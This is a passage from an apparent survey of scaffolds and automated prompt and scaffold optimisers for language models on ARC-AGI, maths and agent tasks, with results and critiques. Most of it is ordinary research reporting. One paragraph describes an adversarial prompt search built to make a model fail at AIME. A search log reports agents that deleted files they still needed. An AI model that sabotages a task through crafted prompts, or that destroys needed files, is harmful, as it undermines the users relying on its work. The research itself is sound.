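| 2 | 1 by 1 | 1 | exception: 1 | 1 |
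| 3 | 2 by 2 | 2 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 by 3 | 3 | max(2, 3) = 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 by 1 | 1 | exception: 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 by 4 | 4 | max(1, 5) = 5 | 4 |

Both rules fit all five demonstration pairs, so testing programs on the pairs can't show which is correct. Like the colour-sorting rule in the first section, the arithmetic rule treats colours as numbers. All five definers in the pipeline wrote the arithmetic rule and produced a border five cells thick. The scaffold merged their identical grids into one wrong answer and had no second answer to submit.

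Four of the orchestrator's five definers did the same. The fifth reported that the explorers' notes conflicted and requested a new search. It listed several formulas that didn't work and raised the possibility that the thickness might depend on the inner shape's dimensions and on whether that shape was square. Its message wrongly gave the gap as 1 in every pair, when it was 2 in three of them, but it was right to raise the question about shape. The two new explorers found the shape rule, and the definer wrote a new program that also fitted every pair.

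The scaffold then had five programs with perfect scores. Four of them produced the same grid, so it merged those four and submitted the two different grids that remained. The second was correct. Without merging, both attempts would have gone to the grid with the border of five.

The orchestrator stops a definer once its program fits every demonstration pair, so this one must have asked for help before it submitted the arithmetic rule. If it had submitted the rule first, as the other four did, it would have had no chance to reconsider. This example therefore differs slightly from the tool's intended use, which is when a program fails on the demonstration pairs.

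### The same scaffolds with a second model

Moghe and Chin repeated the comparison with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Limits on how fast they could call it restricted them to 99 puzzles and three definers, so they cut DeepSeek's results down to match:

| Version | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 15.15% | 17.17% |
| One call, enforced reasoning | 32.32% | 28.28% |
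| Pipeline | 59.60% | 48.48% |
| Orchestrator | 69.70% | 54.55% |

The order is the same for both models. For Qwen, moving from the pipeline to the orchestrator adds 6.06 points, or six puzzles, but the evidence for this gain is weak because the interval runs from 0.00 to 12.12. Moving from enforced reasoning to the pipeline adds about 20 points, a much clearer gain.

The size of the gains depended a good deal on the model, although Moghe and Chin conclude that the scaffold drives them, not the particular model. Qwen did slightly better than DeepSeek with one plain call but 15 points worse with the orchestrator. A scaffold like this can help only if the model can use tools, write useful notes and react to failed tests, and a single-call score measures none of these skills. DeepSeek V3.2's general training included practice as an agent, which may have given it an advantage.

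Other limits apply to both models. The puzzles are public, and Moghe and Chin chose the pipeline's settings using scores on the same 400 puzzles they report. Nearby settings scored within a few points, so choosing them this way probably inflated the result only slightly. They did not test on ARC-AGI-2, and they kept DeepSeek's thinking mode off throughout. With it on, a single call would do much of the exploring that the scaffold organises here, so the gain from the scaffold could be considerably smaller.

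### A competition system that also changed the weights

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much stronger system from December 2026 that uses some of the same ideas. The system competed in ARC Prize 2026 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Its base model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which works inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

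For ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and can change the output grids, whereas the last stage of Moghe and Chin's pipeline only ranks and merges them. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that it can return to after its earlier context is gone.

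The best entry on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard scored 87.22, with four L4 graphics processors and twelve hours. The best on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard scored 75.56, with one RTX PRO 6000 and nine hours. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the public standings during the contest use the semi-private puzzles, so the 87.22 is not directly comparable with the winning score of 91.25% on the private puzzles.

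These are not fixed-model results. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would need 352 GB of memory, and four L4 processors have 96 GB between them. Frieder's system made it fit by changing the weights in several ways:

- Pruning removed some of the model's "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle only part of the text.
- Quantisation rounded the weights of the remaining experts to three bits each.
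- Distillation trained the compressed model to imitate a stronger version, to recover some of the lost accuracy.
- Reinforcement learning trained the weights further for one of the selected entries in each contest, using records of the agents' own work.

None of this training used the test games, but it all happened before or alongside the design of the scaffold. The ARC-AGI-3 entry that used reinforcement learning switched to the newly trained weights six hours into the run.

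Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than from any single component. That is plausible, but the two leaderboard scores are for complete systems, so they don't measure how much any one choice added. To measure the refiner as Moghe and Chin measured their scratchpad, for example, one would have to run the same compressed weights on the same puzzles with and without the refiner.

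## Algorithms that search for better prompts

People wrote and tuned the prompts in the scaffolds described so far. A prompt optimiser is an algorithm that automates this work. It proposes prompts, scores them on example tasks and keeps the better ones. In most current optimisers, a language model proposes the prompts.

### The problem in formal terms

Let f(x, p) be the fixed model's output for task x with prompt p, and let s be a score from 0 to 1 that compares this output with the correct answer y. The aim is to find

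p* = argmax_p E[ s(f(x, p), y) ], using at most B trials

Here argmax_p means the prompt that gives the highest value, and E is the average over all tasks of the relevant kind, including those not used during optimisation. A trial, which many papers call a rollout, is one scored run of the model on one task.

The optimiser has to estimate this average from a sample of tasks. If a prompt gets half the answers right, its score on 45 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points over another prompt is weak evidence that it is better. Picking the prompt with the highest of many such scores also exaggerates how good that prompt is, as explained in a later section.

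Engineers train neural networks using gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the score. Prompt optimisers work without gradients because a prompt can only change by whole tokens, and because companies that sell access to a model usually return only text. Trying every prompt is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

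Prompts are harder to improve when a program calls a model several times. For example, one call might write a search query and a second might answer a question from the results. If the final answer is wrong, the score doesn't show which prompt caused the error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A person can search for a better prompt by hand. They run the prompt on some tasks, read the failures, guess at a cause, edit the prompt and run it again. If a model keeps writing 0.33 where the answer key has 1/3, adding a line asking for exact values can fix it. The algorithms below automate different parts of this routine.

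### Ranking and evolving prompts

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* introduced one of the simplest methods, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It shows a language model a few inputs with their outputs and asks what instruction could have produced the outputs. Software scores the proposed instructions on a small batch of examples, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on further batches, so most trials go to promising prompts. On 24 short language tasks, APE's instructions did as well as human-written ones or better. APE can also generate and rank variants of the best instructions, but the default version omits these extra rounds because they hardly raised the top score.

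*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OPRO, a method in which a model writes new instructions after seeing how earlier ones scored. At each step, the model is given the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best, along with three example questions, and is asked for a new instruction that will score higher. Each step produces eight instructions, and a full run has 200 steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, OPRO scored each instruction on 3.5% of the training questions, or about 260. A full run could therefore use more than 400,000 trials, each testing one instruction on one question.

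The table shows PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the GSM8K test set with several opening phrases. This Google model was trained only to continue text, so each phrase went at the start of its answer.

| Opening phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| The phrase APE had found for an OpenAI model | 58.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% |
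| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." (OPRO) | 80.2% |

Phrases with nearly the same meaning have scores that differ by more than 20 points, so it is hard for a person to guess the best one. APE's phrase had beaten "Let's think step by step" on the OpenAI model but scored 13 points lower than it here.

The gain was smaller with text-bison, a related model trained to follow instructions. OPRO's best prompt reached 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step". Yang and colleagues picked the prompts in these comparisons by test accuracy, which slightly inflates OPRO's results. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tried the method with Meta's LLaMA-2 models and reported that small models have limits as prompt writers.

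*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves the instructions for rewriting prompts as well as the prompts themselves. Each member of its population holds two task prompts and a "mutation prompt", such as a request to say the same thing in other words. The software picks two members, scores them on 100 training questions and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The model sometimes alters a task prompt by following the mutation prompt and sometimes rewrites the mutation prompt itself. Mutation prompts that produce good task prompts therefore tend to survive.

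Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, using a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Its lead of almost 4 points over OPRO is weak evidence that it is the better method, because Promptbreeder applies two prompts in sequence to each question and the two papers' set-ups also differ in other ways. For APE with the same model and test, Fernando and colleagues report 77.9% in the Promptbreeder paper, while Yang and colleagues report 58.8% in the OPRO paper.

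### Choosing instructions and examples together

APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder mainly tune the prompt for a single question. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a programming framework for longer pipelines. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each step, or module, and a compiler writes the prompts.

One of the framework's optimisers is MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It has three stages:

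1. It runs the program on training tasks and saves the runs that end in a correct answer. The inputs and outputs of each module in those runs become worked examples for that module's prompt.
2. A language model writes several instructions for each module, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the examples.
3. The optimiser searches for the best combination of instructions and examples.

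Suppose a program has two modules, each with 18 possible instructions and 18 possible sets of examples. That makes 18⁴, or 104,976, combinations. MIPRO tries one combination at a time on a small batch of tasks. It uses the scores to estimate, with a statistical model, which choices tend to do well, and these estimates guide the next trial. Periodically, MIPRO tests the most promising combination on the full training set.

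Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared the two parts of the prompt using Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The scores are averages of five runs on test data:

| Task | Original prompt | Instructions tuned | Examples tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| ScoNe (logic with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
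| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

On most tasks, good examples helped more than good instructions. The exception was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. In this version, the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state all of those rules, including ones that a handful of examples would miss.

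The gain on heart disease may come mostly from the examples teaching the program the right answer format. The task is a yes-or-no diagnosis, so random guessing would score 50%. A program that scores 26.8% is probably giving many answers in a format the scoring software can't accept.

### How GEPA works

MIPRO learns from a failed trial only that the score was low. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a language model read what happened and work out why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out the algorithm, which runs roughly as follows:

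```
score the original program on every selection task
put it in the pool
until the trials run out:
    choose a parent from the pool
    choose one of its modules, in rotation
    run the parent on 3 training tasks
    save its steps, scores and written feedback
    ask a model to diagnose the faults
        and rewrite that module's prompt
    run the new version on the same 3 tasks
    if it scores higher than the parent:
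        score it on every selection task
        add it to the pool
return the program with the best average
```

The written feedback comes from the scoring software. For coding tasks, it might be the compiler's error message. For HotpotQA, it lists the documents the program still needed to find.

The HotpotQA program searches Wikipedia, summarises what it finds and then searches again. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. After GEPA had revised it several times, the prompt included instructions to look for whatever the first search had missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. It also gave an example in which the first search finds the population of a small parish, but the question is about the wider region, the Madeira archipelago. The second query should then be about the archipelago.

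GEPA does not always build on the prompt with the best average. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four selection tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

GEPA first lists the prompts with the top score on each task. A and B tie for the top score on tasks 1 and 2, A alone has it on task 3, and C alone has it on task 4. GEPA then removes B, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. A now leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with 75% probability and C with 25%.

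An optimiser that always revised the best prompt would use only A, and one that kept the best two would keep A and B. Both would lose C, the only prompt that solves task 4. C may contain an idea that A lacks, and a revised version of C might solve the other tasks too.

When tasks allow partial scores, GEPA's rule for choosing parents can exclude the prompt with the best average. For example, a prompt that scores 0.7 on every task will never become a parent if, on each task, some other prompt scores 0.8, even if those other prompts do badly elsewhere. GEPA can still return the excluded prompt at the end, since it makes that choice by average score.

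GEPA's rule raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by 12.4 points across four benchmarks. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four prompts raised it by 5.1.

GEPA can also merge two programs that descend from the same ancestor, taking each module's prompt from the lineage that improved it. Across six benchmarks, merging raised the score by 1.1 points with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3-8B.

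### GEPA against MIPRO and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks: HotpotQA, HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing private details), IFBench (following precise instructions about the answer) and two sets of maths problems. They compared it with MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights.

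| Method | Qwen3-8B, six benchmarks | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini, six benchmarks | GPT-4.1 mini, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.23 | 27.33 | 53.03 | 49.33 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 20.00 | 58.67 | 51.33 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | 38.00 | | |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 32.00 | 65.22 | 59.33 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 trials per benchmark, about the same as MIPROv2, while GRPO used 24,000. The GEPA runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. On the AIME maths competition, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 12 points with Qwen3-8B, but MIPROv2 had lowered that model's accuracy, which widened the gap. With GPT-4.1 mini, the lead was 8 points.

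GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO by about 6 points on average, and almost all of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both tasks, GEPA's feedback listed the missing documents, whereas GRPO learned from a numerical score. The result shows how useful detailed feedback can be, but it is weaker evidence that changing prompts is generally better than changing weights. On AIME, where a wrong answer reveals much less about its cause, GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points.

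Prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score to 62.03. This improvement was about three quarters as large as the one from tuning prompts on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### Later versions of GEPA

GEPA uses most of its trials to check prompts rather than find new ones. For HotpotQA, it uses six short runs to decide whether to accept a prompt, then tests each accepted prompt on 300 selection tasks. The budget of 6,871 trials therefore allows at most about 21 accepted prompts.

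Several 2026 methods try to use the budget better. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts full checks from 30 to 20 and explores revisions of several parents at once. Its variants came first in seven of ten combinations of model and test, although having several variants gave the method more chances to win. *AdaGEPA* (2026) chooses more carefully which failures the model reads before each revision. With the same number of trials, its average validation scores on six benchmarks were higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it also improved results on average on new examples from three tasks.

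The improvements on competition maths are small. *ROMA* (2026) reports that GEPA+, a variant of GEPA, scored 32.3% on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs, compared with 30.0% for GEPA. The difference is less than one question on the 30-question test.

### Does the extra machinery help?

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested how much of GEPA's gain would remain without its diagnosis of failures and its rule for choosing parent prompts. The control method is close to the original APE. A model writes each prompt from a few random training examples, with no information about why earlier prompts failed. Software then scores each prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples and keeps the best one.

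These are the results with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Benchmark | No optimisation | GEPA | Simple search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

The averages were identical, and the simple search used 55% fewer trials. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA was ahead by 0.4 points. So writing and testing a number of prompts can achieve most of GEPA's average gain.

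The tie depends partly on how Chen set the budgets. The simple search first scored 45.67 on HoVer with 620 trials, and Chen replaced this score with one from a run of about 7,000 trials. With the first score, the simple search would have averaged 59.6. Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of a few points on one benchmark could be due to chance.

GEPA's lead looks more reliable on HotpotQA because its feedback is most informative there. When Chen gave the simple search 6,120 trials on HotpotQA, it scored 63.67 with GPT-4.1 mini, close to GEPA's score, but its score with Qwen3-8B did not improve. On LiveBench-Math, more trials raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

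Chen ran a similar check on StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Without this training, the method did equally well on text classification at about a third of the cost, but scored 1.8 points lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Other comparisons also find that no optimiser performs best in every test. In *promptolution* (2025), most optimisers clearly beat an unoptimised prompt, by up to 15 points on GSM8K. The exceptions were OPRO on GSM8K and GEPA on a sentiment classification test.

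### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

The broadest of these comparisons is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on chess puzzles. Each model received the position as text with a list of the legal moves, and had to find every move of the solution to solve the puzzle. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, six optimisers tuned the prompt on 559 puzzles, and the researchers tested the results on another 559, with three runs for each combination.

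Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.57 points from 26.30% to 33.87% with an optimiser called SIMBA. Like GEPA, SIMBA has a model compare good and bad attempts, and can add rules or worked examples to the prompt. GEPA had the highest median gain and raised the average score of six models, but often by a point or less. MIPROv2 lowered scores more often than it raised them.

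Of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser, 14 showed a significant gain. About two would have done so by chance, so some of the gains are real. But for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, no optimiser improved the average score, and one that only adds worked examples lowered it from 31.72% to 23.20%.

Neither Luna nor Meta's Muse Spark showed a significant gain, and they were the only models that wrote at length before choosing a move. Luna used about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, compared with about 15 for the other text-writing models. A model that already works through the position may benefit less from a prompt, although two of the models that answered immediately didn't gain either.

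Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the bigger model that wrote the new prompts, solved 55.40% of the puzzles with the original sentence, but cost about 54 times as much per move as Flash Lite. A 7-point gain from a better prompt can still be worthwhile for users who can't afford a bigger model.

Tuning also changed the ranking of the models, as Flash Lite overtook Luna and Muse Spark. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings changed on other tasks too, and recommends that developers tune the prompt for each model before choosing one.

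### Competition mathematics

AIME results are hard to interpret because the test is small and the baselines vary. GEPA's 10-point gain with GPT-4.1 mini amounts to three questions out of 30. Without optimisation, Qwen3-8B scored 27.33% in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and 47.33% in Chen's. This 20-point difference between set-ups is larger than any AIME gain from prompt search in either paper. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the optimisers TextGrad and Trace, which lowered GPT-4.1 mini's AIME score by 3 to 4 points.

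Some gains on maths come mostly from changing how the model formats its answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals, write multiple-choice answers in the format of the answer key, and output only the final answer after reasoning. The last instruction cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. A hand-tuned prompt raised the score by 2.0 points, which could be chance.

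Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 mini fail at AIME without changing the task. The resulting prompt surrounded the formatting instruction with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because of a formatting error in which the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

An optimiser can also make a prompt worse in ways the score doesn't measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found that optimisers tended to replace a restriction on the answer's format with encouragement to reason openly. This was harmful when the model's output length was tightly limited.

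A very short opening may be enough to get models that have only learned to continue text to reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared openings of a few tokens with longer ones from GEPA on three sets of maths problems. The short openings scored higher on all three, although GEPA used the correct answers in its search and the method that produced the short openings did not. The comparison includes only one GEPA run per model.

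Another alternative is to keep the prompt and sample more answers. GEPA used 1,839 trials on AIME, enough to sample about 61 answers to each of the 30 test questions, but Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote of that size. Such a vote would have to be repeated for every new question, while an optimised prompt can be reused with little extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested two related methods, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, and found that both performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, in models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

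### Which tasks gain most

The same prompt has to serve every task in a set, so it can only help with what the tasks have in common. Every question in HotpotQA needs the same kind of second search, and GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score there from 38 to 69, its largest gain on any of six benchmarks. The score also rose a lot on PUPA, where a simple rule about removing private details applies to every request. A prompt can help in the same way by specifying a fixed answer format or listing special cases.

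The gain on IFBench was much smaller, at 5 points. Its test questions deliberately use kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training data, so lessons from training help less.

Competition maths problems share a format but need different ideas. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), the original AIME prompt asks the model to think step by step. The optimised version also reminds the model to reread the last sentence of the question, and lists techniques such as modular arithmetic and symmetry. A model trained heavily on maths probably knows most of this already. General advice can even do harm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that optimisers that do well on logical or step-by-step tasks may lower accuracy on maths and on questions that combine several facts.

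A shared prompt is even less likely to help on ARC-AGI, because each puzzle has its own rule. This fits Land's experience that detailed instructions hurt performance on the hardest puzzles. The largest gain on ARC-AGI from this family of methods came from a search in *optimize_anything* (2026) that could also rewrite the code around the model. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on test puzzles from 32.5% to 89.5% and produced an agent that wrote, ran and corrected programs.

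## Algorithms that search for whole scaffolds

The search that gave the largest ARC-AGI gain in the previous section could rewrite the code around the model as well as the prompt. In a search of this kind, each candidate is the program for a whole scaffold. Here is a simplified one for ARC puzzles:

```python
def solve(puzzle, model):
    programs = [model(WRITE, puzzle) for _ in range(5)]
    good = [p for p in programs if fits_all_pairs(p, puzzle)]
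    if not good:
        good = [model(REPAIR, puzzle, p, errors(p, puzzle))
                for p in programs]
    return two_most_common([run(p, puzzle.test_input) for p in good])
```

A prompt optimiser could change only the two texts in capitals. A scaffold search could also ask for fifty programs instead of five, add more rounds of repair, replace the vote or start again with a different design.

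In an interview on the Light Cone podcast (2026), Ian Fischer, co-founder of the start-up Poetiq, described scaffolds that he and his colleagues had earlier built by hand for Gemini 1.5 Flash at Google DeepMind. On their hardest task, careful work on the prompts brought accuracy to about 5%, and adding reasoning strategies written in code raised it to 95%.

### The common loop

Most of these searches follow a procedure that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls sample-evaluate-iterate:

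```
start an archive with a few known scaffolds and their scores
repeat for N rounds:
    a coding model reads earlier scaffolds, scores and logs
    it writes one or more new scaffolds
    software discards any that crash in a short trial
    the fixed model runs the others on the search tasks
    their code, scores and logs go into the archive
pick a scaffold by its score on the search tasks
test it on tasks that played no part in the search
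```

The coding model, or proposer, can be a different model from the one that solves the tasks. The aim is the same as in prompt optimisation, but the proposer writes a program instead of a prompt, and it's harder to find out why a candidate failed. For example, a scaffold might drop a note on turn 3 that the model doesn't need until turn 40. The proposer can't learn this from the final score, so its success depends heavily on what else it can read.

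### Two early searches

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search, which builds an archive of scaffold designs. The archive starts with five standard designs, including majority voting, self-revision and a debate between copies of the model. In each round, GPT-4 describes a design, writes it as a Python function and twice checks whether it is new. If the code crashes, GPT-4 can try to repair it up to five times. Every working design joins the archive with its score.

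Hu and colleagues ran a small experiment on ARC, using 20 easy public training puzzles for the search and 60 for the test, all with grids no larger than 5 by 5. GPT-3.5 solved the puzzles by writing programs. The search ran for 25 rounds and found designs that beat all five standard ones on the test puzzles. In round 3, GPT-4 wrote a scaffold that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 added new kinds of feedback, such as critics that each judge one quality of a program. These ideas did not score well when they first appeared, but the best design combined them, which is a reason to keep weak candidates in the archive.

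Hu and colleagues also tested designs found on one task on other tasks. Designs found on maths problems beat the standard ones by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 points on GSM-Hard. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the maths problems in the search came from MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages. Hu and colleagues report that the designs also beat the standard ones on reading comprehension and with other models, which is better evidence.

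*AFlow* (2024) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node in the tree is a complete scaffold, and the nodes below it are modified versions. When the search returns to a node, the model receives a record of which changes to that scaffold helped and which failed. The search can also return to the blank template in any round, so it isn't limited to refining one design.

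### Meta-Harness: letting the proposer read everything

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, argue that earlier optimisers gave the proposer too little information. They estimate that GEPA supplies about 8,000 tokens of feedback per step, and other methods between 100 and 30,000. Meta-Harness stores the full code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate in ordinary folders. Because one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, far too many for a prompt, the proposer is a coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) that searches the folders and chooses which files to open. In one experiment it read a median of 82 files per round, about equally divided between earlier code and logs. It also chooses which scaffold to build on, without a fixed rule. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds.

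In the first experiment, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B saw labelled examples one at a time and then classified new cases. It had to name the criminal charge in a legal case, the disease behind a set of symptoms or the chemicals needed to make a molecule. The scaffold decided which examples to store and show. Each method could test the same number of scaffolds, and these are accuracies on the search tasks:

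| Method | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, with full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| Independent samples, no search | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| GEPA | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| Meta-Harness, with summaries of the logs | 34.9% | 38.7% |

Without the full logs, Meta-Harness did no better than independent sampling, and summaries of the logs were not an adequate substitute. The methods tested the same number of scaffolds, but Meta-Harness used more compute because its proposer reads far more text than the others.

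On test data, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%. ACE, the best scaffold designed by people, scored 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. About 70% of the lead came from the legal cases, where the chosen scaffold scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. The chosen scaffold lists every possible label, shows the most relevant example of each, and then sets similar examples with different labels side by side. This design suits the legal task, which has 215 possible charges. On nine other classification datasets that the search had not used, the scaffold averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%.

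#### Models that the search had not used

The second experiment tested transfer between models. The scaffold could look up worked solutions in a collection of about 535,000 maths problems, and the search optimised how it did so for GPT-OSS-20B. Lee and colleagues then tested one scaffold on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, averaging three single attempts per problem:

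| Model | No lookup | Keyword lookup | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 32.8% | 34.9% |
| Average, including Gemini 3 Flash | 34.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but the search had used GPT-OSS-20B, so only four were held out. Those four gained about 5 points on average, compared with 3 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the scaffold's benefit was not limited to the model used in the search.

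However, most of that gain came simply from having worked solutions, since plain keyword lookup already added 3.4 of the 4.7 points. Another simple method, retrieving the five problems closest in meaning, averaged 38.1%. The scaffold beat it by 0.7 points, or between one and two problems out of 200.

#### Learning from failed candidates

The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold and scored it on the same tasks, so the results don't show how it would do on new ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two designs the search started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%.

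One search log shows how the proposer used what it read. The starting scaffold scored 64.4% in that run. The first two candidates each fixed a different suspected bug, but both also used a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer concluded that the new prompt had lowered the scores by leading agents to delete files they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes, and the resulting scaffold scored 63.3%.

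After three more failures, it left the existing logic alone and added only a step that runs before the first call and lists the files, programming languages and other tools available on the machine. This saves the agent a few turns of looking around. The new scaffold was the best candidate of the run.

A better scaffold may make a model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports three searches on each of three benchmarks and measures the results with up to 64 or 128 attempts per task. On every benchmark, the average gain was smaller at the largest number of attempts than with a single attempt. This suggests that the new scaffolds mostly helped with tasks the model could already solve occasionally.

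### Models that rewrite their own scaffold

In *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model can change part of its scaffold while it works. It can save facts, reusable programs called skills, job descriptions for helper agents, and instructions that software adds to later prompts. The software keeps old versions of these so that a bad edit can be undone. The model can't change the base prompt.

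Karten and colleagues report that Prime Agent raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5% in a single run. They compare this result with scores published by others, because their own runs of Claude Code and Codex scored lower than the companies had reported. They state that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. They also didn't run Prime Agent with self-editing switched off, so they didn't measure how much self-editing improved the score.

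Prime Agent was compared with three other whole scaffolds on nine long-context tasks, with both scaffolds in each comparison using the same model. It scored higher than Pi-mono on eight tasks with GLM-5.2, higher than Claude Code on six with Claude Opus 5, and higher than Codex on six with GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the differences were only a point or two.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measured self-improvement directly. Each model wrote an ARC-AGI-3 scaffold from a minimal starting point and used it to play five public games. It then revised the scaffold twice, each time after reading the logs and scores. The researchers tested every version on those five games and on 20 other public games that had no influence on the revisions. They ran the whole procedure 27 times, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

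| Games | Average RHAE before revision | Change after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five games used for feedback | 26.13 | +8.42 |
| Twenty other games | 24.54 | +2.80 |

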